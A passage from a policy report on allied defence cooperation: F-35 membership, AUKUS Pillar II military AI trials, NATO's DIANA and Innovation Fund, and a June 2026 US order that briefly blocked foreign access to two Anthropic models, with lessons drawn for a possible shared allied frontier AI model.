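- Switzerland kept its order, but decided in December 2025 to take fewer than the planned 36 aircraft. Its quarrel with Washington was over the price.
- Portugal, which had made no commitment, said in March 2025 that it was reconsidering its options.
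- Denmark announced in October 2025 that it would buy 16 more, despite the threats over Greenland.

Britain also chose to buy more F-35s in 2025, including 12 to take part in NATO's nuclear mission. Countries that already flew the F-35 mostly stayed with it, and the clearest refusal came from a country that had not ordered any. Those that stayed may have trusted American assurances, but they may equally have found it too expensive to leave. Bronk estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

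The United States has its own reasons not to cut anyone off. Doing so would break agreements, disrupt a shared supply chain and frighten other customers. Turkey's removal shows that the United States will accept some of these consequences, though in that case it had a specific security reason and the backing of other partners. It has not cut off a loyal member for purely political reasons.

### Who went on designing fighters

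The F-35 programme gave its members a better aircraft than most of them could have built, and in much larger numbers than any European programme could have supplied. Apart from its poor readiness, the aircraft is well suited to governments that mainly need to fight beside the United States, and flying the same aircraft as the Americans makes joint operations easier. If a government wants to act alone, the programme meets its needs only as long as Washington does not object.

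It is less clear that the F-35 replaced national programmes. Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands had already bought American F-16s, and Canada had abandoned its last advanced domestic fighter, the Avro Arrow, in 1959. These countries had no national stealth fighter to give up, and without the F-35 they would probably have bought another foreign jet.

The members and customers with a strong aircraft industry, by contrast, kept designing fighters even though they had access to the F-35. Britain and Italy fly the F-35 but are developing another fighter with Japan in GCAP. South Korea buys F-35s and is building a fighter of its own. Turkey started its own fighter project while it was an F-35 partner. These countries had several motives, including jobs, design skills and the need to replace older aircraft, so their choices do not prove that they distrust the United States. But the events of 2025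 gave them another reason to continue. Bronk thinks GCAP has become more attractive because it offers greater operational sovereignty.

An AI project led by the United States would probably divide its members similarly. It could satisfy allies that have no frontier developer and would otherwise buy access from an American company. An ally with a serious AI industry, such as France, might join for the capability but keep its own programme as insurance. To persuade such an ally to give up that programme, the United States would have to offer terms closer to Israel's than to Britain's.

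## AUKUS Pillar II: three allies sharing military AI

Australia, Britain and the United States have exchanged military AI models since 2023 under AUKUS, a pact they announced in September 2021. Its first pillar, by far the larger, will provide Australia with conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other military technology. It has no central product like the F-35, and each country still buys its own equipment.

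*AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*, a briefing by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, lists the main fields: undersea warfare, hypersonic missiles and defences against them, quantum technology, AI and autonomy, cyber operations, and electronic warfare (jamming and deceiving an enemy's sensors and radios). The partners also run competitions for companies with useful ideas.

A joint working group handles AI and autonomy. Its British lead in 2024 was Commodore Rachel Singleton, head of the Defence AI Centre. The main project is Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT), for which the partners signed a formal arrangement in 2024. According to a written answer by Pollard in Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026), the partners will jointly develop AI for uncrewed systems, make those systems more dependable, and enable each country's equipment to work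 with the others', but the scope does not include a general-purpose model.

Before Pillar II's trials, British and American defence laboratories had signed a four-year agreement on AI research and demonstrated a common platform for sharing data and algorithms, according to ITPro's *UK and US defence labs collaborate on mission-ready AI tech*.

### Upavon, TORVICE and Project Convergence

On 28 April 2023, uncrewed aircraft carrying AI from all three countries worked as a swarm to detect and track military targets at Upavon, an airfield in Wiltshire. A detection model learns to recognise a vehicle from examples, so it may fail when the terrain or the type of vehicle is unfamiliar. The partners dealt with this by retraining their models in flight. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2023), they did this "at the edge", meaning on or near the aircraft instead of in a distant data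 centre. They also ran one another's models on their own aircraft. According to the US Department of War's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*, sharing both models and the data behind them reduces duplicated work.

Later that year the partners tested how such systems cope with attack. In a South Australian trial called TORVICE, short for Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment, unarmed British and American robotic vehicles stood in for missile launchers and other uncrewed vehicles. Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with their navigation, to see whether they could finish their missions and stay connected. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) gives no figures for how the vehicles fared. The partners mainly shared knowledge of weaknesses,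 which required some trust from Britain and the United States because Australian scientists could learn how to disable their vehicles.

The third trial took place in 2024 as part of Project Convergence, a large American-led exercise. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace and looked for targets on the ground, which a human operator could then attack in a simulated strike. A joint team retrained the models and loaded them onto the aircraft. The countries exchanged both data and control of the drones. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, told the Australian Department of Defence (2024) that the coalition was stronger because its AI no longer learned only from American operational data. Junior partners in a weapons programme usually contribute money or factories, but here they contributed data that the United States could not easily have produced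 itself.

The official accounts do not show that any of the three trials led directly to equipment in regular use. In December 2023 the defence ministers announced that RAAIT technologies would enter national programmes during 2024. In August 2024 the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* still referred to putting them onto national platforms "once proven".

Progress is hard to judge from the announcements. Sixteen months after Upavon, the British government reported that the three nations had integrated autonomy and AI "for the first time". A ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026) then dated the "first-ever integration of AI-enabled autonomous systems" to an exercise in 2025. Each claim may be true of a particular combination of equipment, but together they make it difficult to tell a new capability from another demonstration.

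### From trials to regular use

The trials continued after 2024, increasingly at sea. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* describes most of the trials below, and *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026) describes the last.

| Date | Place | What the partners tried |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Australian and US coasts | Controlling each other's uncrewed systems from the opposite side of the Pacific |
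| July 2025 | Australia | AI and uncrewed systems that detect and delay a landing from the sea; AI that finds submarines |
| Late 2025 | Australia's east coast | About 30 new capabilities, with more than 200 people |
| March 2026 | Salisbury Plain, England | Drones, and a shared command hub that exchanges sensor data in near real time |
| July 2026 | Hawaii | Uncrewed vehicles that protect cables and other equipment on the seabed |
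| October 2026 | Southern California | Autonomous and crewed vessels and equipment in a maritime demonstration |

The submarine-finding software has come closest to regular use. The P-8 patrol aircraft drops sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines, and the crew has to pick out the sound of a submarine from a lot of other noise. The three countries developed algorithms that do this faster than human operators could alone, and ran them on an Australian P-8 for the first time in July 2025. All three fly the P-8, so they did not have to adapt the software to different aircraft. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Sir Stephen Lovegrove, then the British prime minister's special representative on AUKUS, named sonobuoys as the area of most notable progress.

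The partners are also building an "AI Toolbox" to train, retrain and share models quickly. They have tried early versions at a British Army experiment. If the toolbox works, it may stay useful longer than any single model, because the armed forces will need to update their AI whenever an enemy changes its equipment or tactics.

In late 2025, Air Marshal Tim Jones told British MPs "We are not scaling these things yet", according to UK Defence Journal's *AUKUS Pillar Two lacks focus and delivery say MPs*. At the same hearing, Fred Thomas, one of the MPs, questioned whether recent exercises counted as a success for Pillar II, since the countries had developed the equipment separately and only connected it afterwards. His criticism is a little harsh, because allies who expect to fight together gain a lot from equipment that can exchange data. But it reflects the main difference between Pillar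 II and the Eurofighter or the F-35, which is that the Pillar II partners connect their national programmes and have not replaced them with a joint one.

### The 2024 export exemption

ITAR used to require a licence for most transfers of American military technology to Australia or Britain. Since September 2024, an exemption has allowed much of this trade without one. Congress authorised it in a defence act of December 2023, and the State Department issued the final rule on 30 December 2025. Britain and Australia changed their own rules to match. In April 2024, the United States also dropped many licence requirements for dual-use goods going to the two countries.

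To use the exemption, a British or Australian company needs government approval to join a list of authorised users, and everyone else involved in the transaction must be on that list or registered with the State Department. More than 700 British and Australian organisations have joined.

To qualify for the exemption, the technology must also not be on a list of excluded sensitive items, which still need a licence. According to the State Department, the list kept only about 18 per cent of relevant requests out of the exemption in one sample period. That figure counts all requests equally, and because the list covers the most sensitive technology, the 18 per cent may well include much of what the partners most want to develop together. For example, the list includes classified payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles and ways to make those vehicles harder to detect. Such payloads became the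 subject of Pillar II's first large project in 2026.

On 30 May 2026, the three defence ministers promised to narrow the list, in the US Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*. When Squire Patton Boggs reviewed the promise, no amendment had appeared, and companies still had to follow the old list. The June order against allied access to two AI models came within weeks of the promise.

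Reports from industry are mixed. Lovegrove told MPs that the ITAR changes made a difference to almost every company. But the Commons Defence Committee wants more British firms, especially small ones, to use the new rules, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of its findings, *8th Report* (2026). Sofi describes fears in industry that harsh penalties for minor mistakes could outweigh the benefits, particularly for start-ups. The exemption also does not help a company whose staff lack the right security clearance. The engineering firm Mott MacDonald told the committee that experts can lose their clearance while supporting an AUKUS partner and must apply again when they return. The United States and Australia do not recognise each other's clearances, so researchers must go through vetting twice.

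The exemption has a firmer legal basis than Roosevelt's wartime promises to Churchill, because Congress voted for it. But it only removes the need for a licence, and gives nobody a right to receive the technology. An American AI developer could refuse to give its model weights to the British defence ministry even if the law allowed the transfer.

### The American review and a shorter list of projects

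The Pentagon began a review of AUKUS in June 2025, which delayed decisions in all three countries. Britain had carried out its own review the year before, and Lovegrove, who led it, found "too many ideas in pillar 2 for my comfort". Many of the technologies had been immature when the leaders chose them in 2021, and he recommended concentrating people and money on far fewer. By November 2025 British and Australian officials had agreed on about four areas, which they kept secret, but they could not go ahead until the Americans finished their review. Meanwhile, companies had been spending money based on guesses about what the governments would want.

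In December 2025 the defence ministers met at the Pentagon and declared a shared intent to move "full steam ahead" (Australian Department of Defence, *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting*, 2025). The lead nation had held up its partners' plans for months by reconsidering its own, although it had not withdrawn.

The ministers announced the first "signature project" in Singapore in May 2026. The partners will make payloads, such as sensors and weapons, for uncrewed undersea vehicles, and the systems that let each country's vehicles use them. Deliveries should start in 2027. John Healey, then British defence secretary, admitted that AUKUS had until then "talked too much and delivered too little". Richard Marles, his Australian counterpart, said all three countries were putting in "real money", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers'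 Meeting, Singapore* (2026). Britain is contributing £150 million, a small fraction of what it plans to spend on the GCAP fighter.

The UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) describes two phases. In the first, each country will develop its own payload, with a different effect, that fits the others' vehicles. In the second, the partners will design and produce payloads together. This order should avoid much of the bargaining that slowed the Eurofighter, because the partners don't have to agree on a single design at the start. But the first deliveries will show little about whether the three countries can develop a complex weapon jointly.

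These vehicles will probably rely heavily on AI, but the project is not an AI programme. In October 2026 the governments had still not said what would follow the project, according to Shephard's *Five years on*. The Commons Defence Committee had concluded in April that Pillar II was making "inadequate" progress and rapidly losing credibility. It wanted plans to admit more countries paused until the three allies could show results.

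### A British-American partnership and a warning from Canberra

In September 2026 Britain and the United States announced an AI and autonomy partnership of their own. It brings together Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which reports directly to the head of the armed forces, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The two bodies will work on protecting critical infrastructure and on AI that both countries' forces can use together in places such as sea lanes and airspace. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the British government had published no budget, timetable or list of projects.

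The two governments have not abandoned Pillar II, and on the same occasion Britain announced that one of its uncrewed submarines had fired an American torpedo. But Australia, which hosted TORVICE and several of the later trials, is not a member of the new partnership. The two governments may have chosen to work without a third because two can often agree faster than three. If most of the advanced AI work moves to the new partnership, Pillar II will matter less as a model for a wider alliance. Britain also signed a non-binding declaration on AI cooperation with Ukraine in August, so it seems to be seeking several partners for military AI.

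In December 2026, Bryce Barros, a fellow of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, examined the gap between trials and equipment. ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026) warns that Pillar II risks generating activity without consistently delivering anything armed forces can use. Barros wants the partners to start with a shared military problem instead of a technology. They would first check whether existing equipment or a change of tactics could solve it, and develop something new only for whatever those could not solve. He would judge success by how well a system performs and how quickly it reaches its first users, rather than relying on the number of demonstrations.

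By that measure, the AI work has been slow. More than three and a half years after Upavon, the sonobuoy software is the clearest example of a jointly developed product on an operational type of aircraft, and the public evidence for it comes from an exercise. Governments have reasons not to advertise which AI their forces use, so there may be more progress than is publicly known. Still, Jones's remark about scaling suggests that a lack of publicity is not the only problem.

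### The Genesis Mission and allied access to supercomputers

Sofi, an AI governance researcher, thinks Pillar II lacks computing power. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which links the US Department of Energy's supercomputers into a platform for AI research. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, all of them American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The order allows companies to take part through cooperative research and development agreements, a long-established kind of contract that settles matters such as who owns the results. It has one sentence on other countries, about exploring collaboration "to the extent appropriate".

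Sofi sees three other ways for allies to get this much computing power, but none satisfies him. They could build their own supercomputers, as Britain plans to do by 2027. They could rent from commercial providers, as Australia is doing with a top-secret cloud from Amazon. Or they could ask for time on American machines case by case, without agreed rules on data or ownership. He would prefer to offer Australia and Britain the kind of agreement the companies have. Officials would approve some subjects in advance, such as quantum computing and autonomous systems, review more exploratory work individually, and notify Congress of large allocations.

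Ownership would be a delicate issue. Sofi wants Australia to keep control of a model trained on Australian submarine recordings, even if the training took place on an American supercomputer, with technical safeguards to prevent the US government from accessing it. Australia would have to trust those safeguards on a machine in an American laboratory. Sofi acknowledges that disruptions to American intelligence sharing have given Australians reason to doubt whether such arrangements would be safe from politics.

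He overstates his evidence when he says in his title that Washington "locked allies out". The sentence he quotes from the order leaves foreign collaboration to officials' discretion. His narrower point, that companies have an established route and allies do not, fits what happened later. The ministers' joint statement of May 2026 covers submarines, undersea payloads and export rules but does not mention supercomputers. The British-American partnership of September could in principle provide access, but no list of its projects has been published and there is no sign that it does.

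Sofi may also overstate how much computing power Pillar II needs now. He says that training large models to interpret sonar data and recommend weapons takes the most powerful supercomputers. The models in the AUKUS trials must have been far smaller, because the partners could retrain them during a flight. Pillar II's shortage of finished equipment has more to do with slow decisions, unclear orders and small budgets than with computing power. Access to Genesis would matter much more if the partners tried to train larger models.

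### From narrow tools to a frontier model

The kind of military AI that AUKUS has tested is relatively easy to share. A model that finds submarines in sonobuoy recordings does one job, and each country can keep a copy. Someone who stole the model could learn how to evade it but would gain little else. The partners also have a strong reason to share it, because they may have to hunt the same submarines and each country's recordings can improve the model for all of them.

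A frontier model is much harder to share, because a stolen copy would give a rival most of its abilities, from writing software to planning operations. Australian sonar data would add little to its main training. The United States would therefore have less to gain from its partners and more to lose by giving them the weights. Its willingness to exchange target detectors at Upavon is weak evidence that it would share a frontier model.

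Pillar II also does not really test whether a joint project can satisfy an ally's military motive. Each member keeps its own forces, equipment and AI programmes and decides when to use them, so none has had to give anything up. (China has objected to AUKUS from the start, though mainly because of the submarines.) Pillar II is more useful as a guide to what the members of a joint project could do once they have a frontier model. They could each adapt a copy, test the copies against each other's attacks, and share improvements through something like the AI Toolbox. This would give junior partners a useful role even if they had contributed little to training the model.

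They would still need to get the model from somewhere, and neither Britain nor Australia has a frontier AI company of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent company owns the models.

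## NATO's DIANA and Innovation Fund: many members, small sums

NATO supports new military technology, including AI, through two bodies that have far more members than AUKUS. All 32 allies belong to the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which gives grants and training to small companies. The NATO Innovation Fund invests money from 25 allies in companies. Neither body builds weapons or trains large AI models itself, and no ally has to buy what the companies make.

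### How DIANA works

NATO leaders agreed to create DIANA in June 2021, and their foreign ministers endorsed its charter the following April. According to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025), each member country has one representative on the board, and DIANA reports to the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main decision-making body. The board sets the priorities, and a managing director runs the organisation from London, with smaller offices in Halifax, Canada, and Tallinn, Estonia.

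Each year DIANA publishes a set of military problems, which it calls challenges, and invites companies to propose solutions. The ten areas for 2026 included energy, uncrewed systems, operations in extreme environments and "data assisted decision making", according to NATO (2025). Under the charter, managers should run a challenge only if several allies, or NATO itself, are likely to adopt the results. The technology must have a civilian market as well as a military use. It must already work in a laboratory but not yet be in military use. James Appathurai, who was then running DIANA, said in DSEI Gateway's *NATO DIANA* (2025) that he wanted to attract companies that "haven't necessarily thought about defence".

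A company accepted by DIANA receives €100,000 and spends six months in the programme. It gets training and mentors at one of 16 accelerator sites, introductions to investors and military users, and access to more than 200 test centres, mostly in existing universities and research institutes. DIANA takes no shares in the company but requires it to take part in the programme and report on its progress. A few companies go on to a second phase, now called Mission Track, where each receives another €300,000 and more help getting its technology into military use.

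NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025) criticised DIANA for paying companies in advance without asking how they spent the money, and for leaving an audit clause out of its agreements. DIANA agreed to require financial reports but objected to paying the first grant of €100,000 in instalments, because it expected companies to use most of the money to attend the programme. The grant therefore pays more for a company's time and travel than for engineering.

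### The Innovation Fund and the allies outside it

A group of allies set up the Innovation Fund in 2022 with €1 billion to invest over 15 years. On 21 November 2026 Canada became the 25th member and the first from North America, according to the Department of National Defence's *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (2026). Its contribution of about €65 million raised the fund's total to more than €1.1 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m*.

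Seven allies remain outside the Innovation Fund: the United States, France, Albania, Croatia, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovenia. The United States and France matter most for AI, since American companies lead the field and France has Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models. The other five have no comparable industry, so a strong technology sector cannot be the only reason for staying out.

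The fund buys shares in young companies whose products are based on new science or engineering, and helps them find government customers. It gives priority to companies that have been through DIANA and have their headquarters in one of the fund's member countries, which excludes American and French companies. Its holdings include Tekever, which makes drones that use AI, and Stark, which makes uncrewed systems for air, land and sea, according to F4 Fund, an investor directory. The fund also invests in other funds. In July 2026 it backed a €197 million fund run by Expeditions, a Warsaw firm that invests in European defence start-ups (NATO Innovation Fund, 2026).

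That month, as NATO leaders met in Ankara, the fund also joined nine banks, including Barclays, BNP Paribas and Citi, in committing to finance defence. According to the NATO Innovation Fund (2026), the group had already mobilised $217 billion, more than 150 times the fund's own size. The group mobilised this money before making the commitment, so it is not evidence that the new network has attracted any capital.

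### The record since 2023

DIANA has expanded quickly, but mostly in its first phase.

| Cohort | First phase | Second phase | Share that advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 44 companies | 10 | 23% |
| 2025 | 73 | 15 | 21% |
| 2026 | 150 | 15 | 10% |

For 2026, 3,680 companies applied to DIANA, according to DSEI Gateway's *NATO DIANA downselects record number of companies for 2026*. DIANA selected 150 of them, about one in 25, from 24 countries (NATO DIANA, 2025). Only 15 of the 150 reached Mission Track, the same number as the year before, when the cohort was half the size. Those 15 work in cybersecurity, biotechnology, communications, uncrewed vehicles, space and maritime defence (NATO DIANA, 2026).

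AI was not prominent at first. The ten companies that reached the second phase in 2024 worked on technologies such as quantum sensors, antennas and laser communications, and *NATO shepherds 10 firms whose tech could help the alliance* (Albon, 2024) describes none of them as an AI company. In July 2026, however, DIANA and NATO's operational command chose ten companies for a challenge on AI and software for military planning. Halldale's *NATO Selects Ten Companies for Decision Challenge* reports that each will receive €100,000 and that NATO commands will assess their work at a demonstration by December.

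The companies are adding tools to Maven Smart System NATO, which combines data from many sources to help commanders follow events, choose targets and plan operations. The officer in charge of Maven at NATO's military headquarters said it was the first time DIANA had paired companies directly with the people who would use their products. This is close to what Barros recommended for AUKUS Pillar II. The challenge gives small firms a way into NATO's headquarters, but one large American company, Palantir, still supplies the underlying system.

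DIANA's critics say that too few of its inventions reach armed forces. Appathurai replied that its companies had signed various contracts with governments, and that large defence firms had bought some of these companies or begun working with them. DSEI Gateway cites Lobster Robotics, a Dutch company from the first cohort, which won a contract from the Netherlands defence ministry for autonomous underwater vehicles and has also worked with the Estonian Navy. Appathurai said he would judge DIANA partly by how much faster companies win such contracts.

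A few examples cannot settle the argument, because companies that beat 24 other applicants might well have found military customers without DIANA. A fair test would compare them with firms that narrowly missed selection. DIANA is also young. When it became a NATO body in July 2023, its managing director was the only permanent civilian employee, and it still had just 65 staff at the end of 2024. Adoption may remain slow even as DIANA matures, though, because it does not buy equipment for the allies' armed forces. After a successful trial, a company must still persuade defence ministries one by one, each with its own budget and rules.

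On 29 October 2026 DIANA signed a memorandum with Ukraine, its first with a country outside NATO. The memorandum will help Ukrainian developers understand NATO's requirements, find test sites and increase production, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO and Ukraine deepen tech ties, citing lessons from wartime innovation* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and NATO DIANA sign a memorandum to deepen defense innovation cooperation* (2026) adds that joint projects will get extra funding. Ukraine offers experience of improving weapons during a war, which no ally can match. Ukraine's contribution, like Australia's data in the AUKUS trials, does not depend on how much money it has.

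### Seven years of funding for one model

DIANA's budget was €30 million in 2024, and it asked members for €50 million for 2025, the latest total in its published accounts. The Innovation Fund's €1.1 billion, spread over 15 years, comes to about €73 million a year. Counting DIANA's 2025 request, the two total about €123 million a year, or roughly $140 million.

In mid-2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, said that models then in training cost about $1 billion. DIANA and the fund would need their entire income for about seven years to pay for one such model. Training has become more expensive since then, so the gap is wider now. Most of their money goes to other technologies or to running costs. Of the €24.5 million DIANA spent in 2024, companies received about €11.4 million.

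The two budgets are modest even for supporting start-ups. European defence technology companies raised nearly $9 billion in 2025, over a third of it from American investors, according to *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (Kliman, 2026). The two NATO bodies' yearly funding is less than 2 per cent of that total.

Some allies paid even these small sums late. During 2024 DIANA asked members for almost €10 million towards its 2023 costs, and they still owed €5.6 million of that at the end of 2024. DIANA had kept going with an advance from NATO's military budget. An AI project with chips on order and a data centre under construction would need far more money, and could not easily borrow it from another part of the alliance.

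Members also want facilities at home. In October 2025 Appathurai said that DIANA planned no more sites. In June 2026, however, its board approved a proposal to include five new Romanian test centres in the 2027 budget, and Romania also proposed an accelerator in Bucharest (Anghelache and Klodnischi, 2026, *NATO DIANA Board of Directors approves inclusion of five new Romania-based Testing*). The Eurofighter partners similarly demanded their own assembly lines, at much greater cost. Extra test centres do less harm because they can specialise.

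### American and European rules for military AI

Allies disagree about what armed forces should let AI do. In 2024, 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on responsible military AI, drawn up at an international conference. Kliman, writing for the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, reports that the United States has since moved away from it. American forces, like those of Israel and Ukraine, use AI throughout their operations, including to find targets. Most European allies have been more restrained, although the European Union has no explicit rules for military AI.

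Kliman warns that without a minimum standard for particular uses, allies will struggle to field equipment that works together. If governments wrote conflicting standards into law, companies might have to develop separate products for each side of the Atlantic. He suggests starting with less controversial uses, such as logistics, cyber defence and intelligence processing, and leaving lethal targeting for later.

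The gap may be narrower in practice than in official statements, since NATO's own Maven system supports targeting. Some of Kliman's easier uses are also hard to separate from the harder ones. Cyber defence relies on the same skills as attack, and AI-processed intelligence may lead directly to an air strike.

DIANA can largely avoid this dispute because each government decides what to buy and how to use it. Members of a shared frontier project would face it, because someone would have to decide which requests the model should be trained to refuse, including whether it should help select targets, and how closely a person must check its work. With a single shared service, either the most cautious member would restrict everyone or the lead nation would impose its own rules. Giving each member a copy to adapt would let it follow its own law, but a government might still object that it had paid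 for a model that an ally was using in ways it considered wrong. Germany's long refusal to let Britain sell Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia suggests how much trouble such an objection could cause.

### Why so many allies joined

Every ally has joined DIANA because membership is cheap and commits them to little. Under NATO's formula for common costs, the United States and Germany each owed about 16 per cent in 2025, so the largest national bill for DIANA that year was around €8 million. Members do not have to share secret designs, accept another government's veto or promise to buy anything. The Innovation Fund requires a larger and longer commitment, and seven allies have stayed out.

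For the same reason, DIANA gives members no cause to stop their national work. Britain hosts DIANA's head office, but in 2025 it set up its own agency, UK Defence Innovation. That agency has at least £400 million a year, more than three times the yearly funding of both NATO bodies. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit received nearly $1 billion in 2024. Kliman notes that many European governments want a domestic defence technology industry for its jobs and economic growth, and a grant programme open to all 32 allies cannot guarantee any of them such an industry.

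Rivals have little reason to fear a programme on this scale, so it is almost no guide to how they would react to an allied frontier model. The companies in DIANA's network could still build military tools on top of such a model, and its test centres could check those tools under realistic conditions.

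## The June 2026 US order that cut allies off from two AI models

The small companies in NATO's network would need to build on someone else's frontier model, and for most allies that means an American one. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its two newest models. The order made no exception for allies, who were only customers, and it stayed in force for 18 days.

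The models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, are two versions of one system. Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Anthropic offers it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and is for general use. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency, which handles American electronic intelligence, to use Mythos in operations against adversaries. An allied government could therefore want Mythos for military purposes as well as to protect its banks and power stations.

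### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Customers could still use its older models.

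The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had acted after Amazon raised a security concern, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 26 June he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100, all American. Their foreign employees could use the model too. A British engineer at one of them could therefore use Mythos 5 again, while the British government still needed a licence.

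| From | Customers with Mythos 5 | Customers with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected organisations | Anyone |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | More than 100 American institutions | None |
| 1 July | American organisations, with foreign ones to follow | Anyone |

On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

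### The "is-informed" letter

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for exports that would not otherwise require one. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says no previous letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

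Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation is about hostile countries, but Lutnick applied the requirement to all foreigners. This has some logic, since a Chinese agency might reach a model through a company in an allied country. But Lutnick did not exempt allied governments, though he could have done so and still dealt with that risk.

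The relaxed export rules for Australia and Britain did not help them. The ITAR exemption did not apply because Anthropic's models came under Commerce's separate rules for dual-use technology. The letter created a new requirement under those rules that covered Australians and Britons along with everyone else.

American export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", which is why the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that the model weights stay on American servers and only access to the model's abilities crosses the border. Commerce had said in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access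 when Lutnick sent his letter. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain his legal basis and evidence. None of the twelve questions in their letter concerned allies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### Project Glasswing and who gets in

Selected organisations get access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 with about 50 members. They used an early version, Mythos Preview, to search their own software for flaws, and soon found more than 10,000 serious ones. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Many of them run power, water, health or communications services, or maintain software on which governments rely. Bloomberg's *Anthropic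 Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic would not name the new members.

Anthropic chooses the members, and each must meet its security requirements. The US government is also involved in admissions, though less visibly. Anthropic worked with the government before the June expansion and again when releasing Mythos 5. For four days at the end of June, the government directly decided who got access through Lutnick's list. Anthropic has not needed a licence since then, but because it has promised to coordinate with Washington, a rejected applicant cannot easily tell who refused. Semafor also reported that American officials had objected to some partners as too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

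The European Union had to negotiate for months over access to Mythos. TNW (2026) reported that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access because Mythos had found flaws in systems their banks used and no European institution could see the findings. Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco at the end of May, and the company offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the two sides still had to settle how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

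Chatham House describes the EU as losing its access days later because of the order, but Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that ENISA did not yet have a working connection and that the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. The order interrupted a negotiation, which is less serious than cutting off a service the agency already relied on.

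### Allied access after the order

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, about three months after the offer. It may use the model only for defence, and it did not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* also lists NATO among the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing. Newman's (2026) *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* reports that OpenAI had by then given ENISA GPT-5.6-Cyber and its newest general model, GPT-6 Astra.

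Britain started from a better position. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was the only non-American organisation allowed to judge the safety of the first Mythos, according to the Washington think tank CEPA. But Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it gave the model to comparable American organisations. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. Anthropic gave no public explanation. This may have been a single decision rather than a new policy, since OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time.

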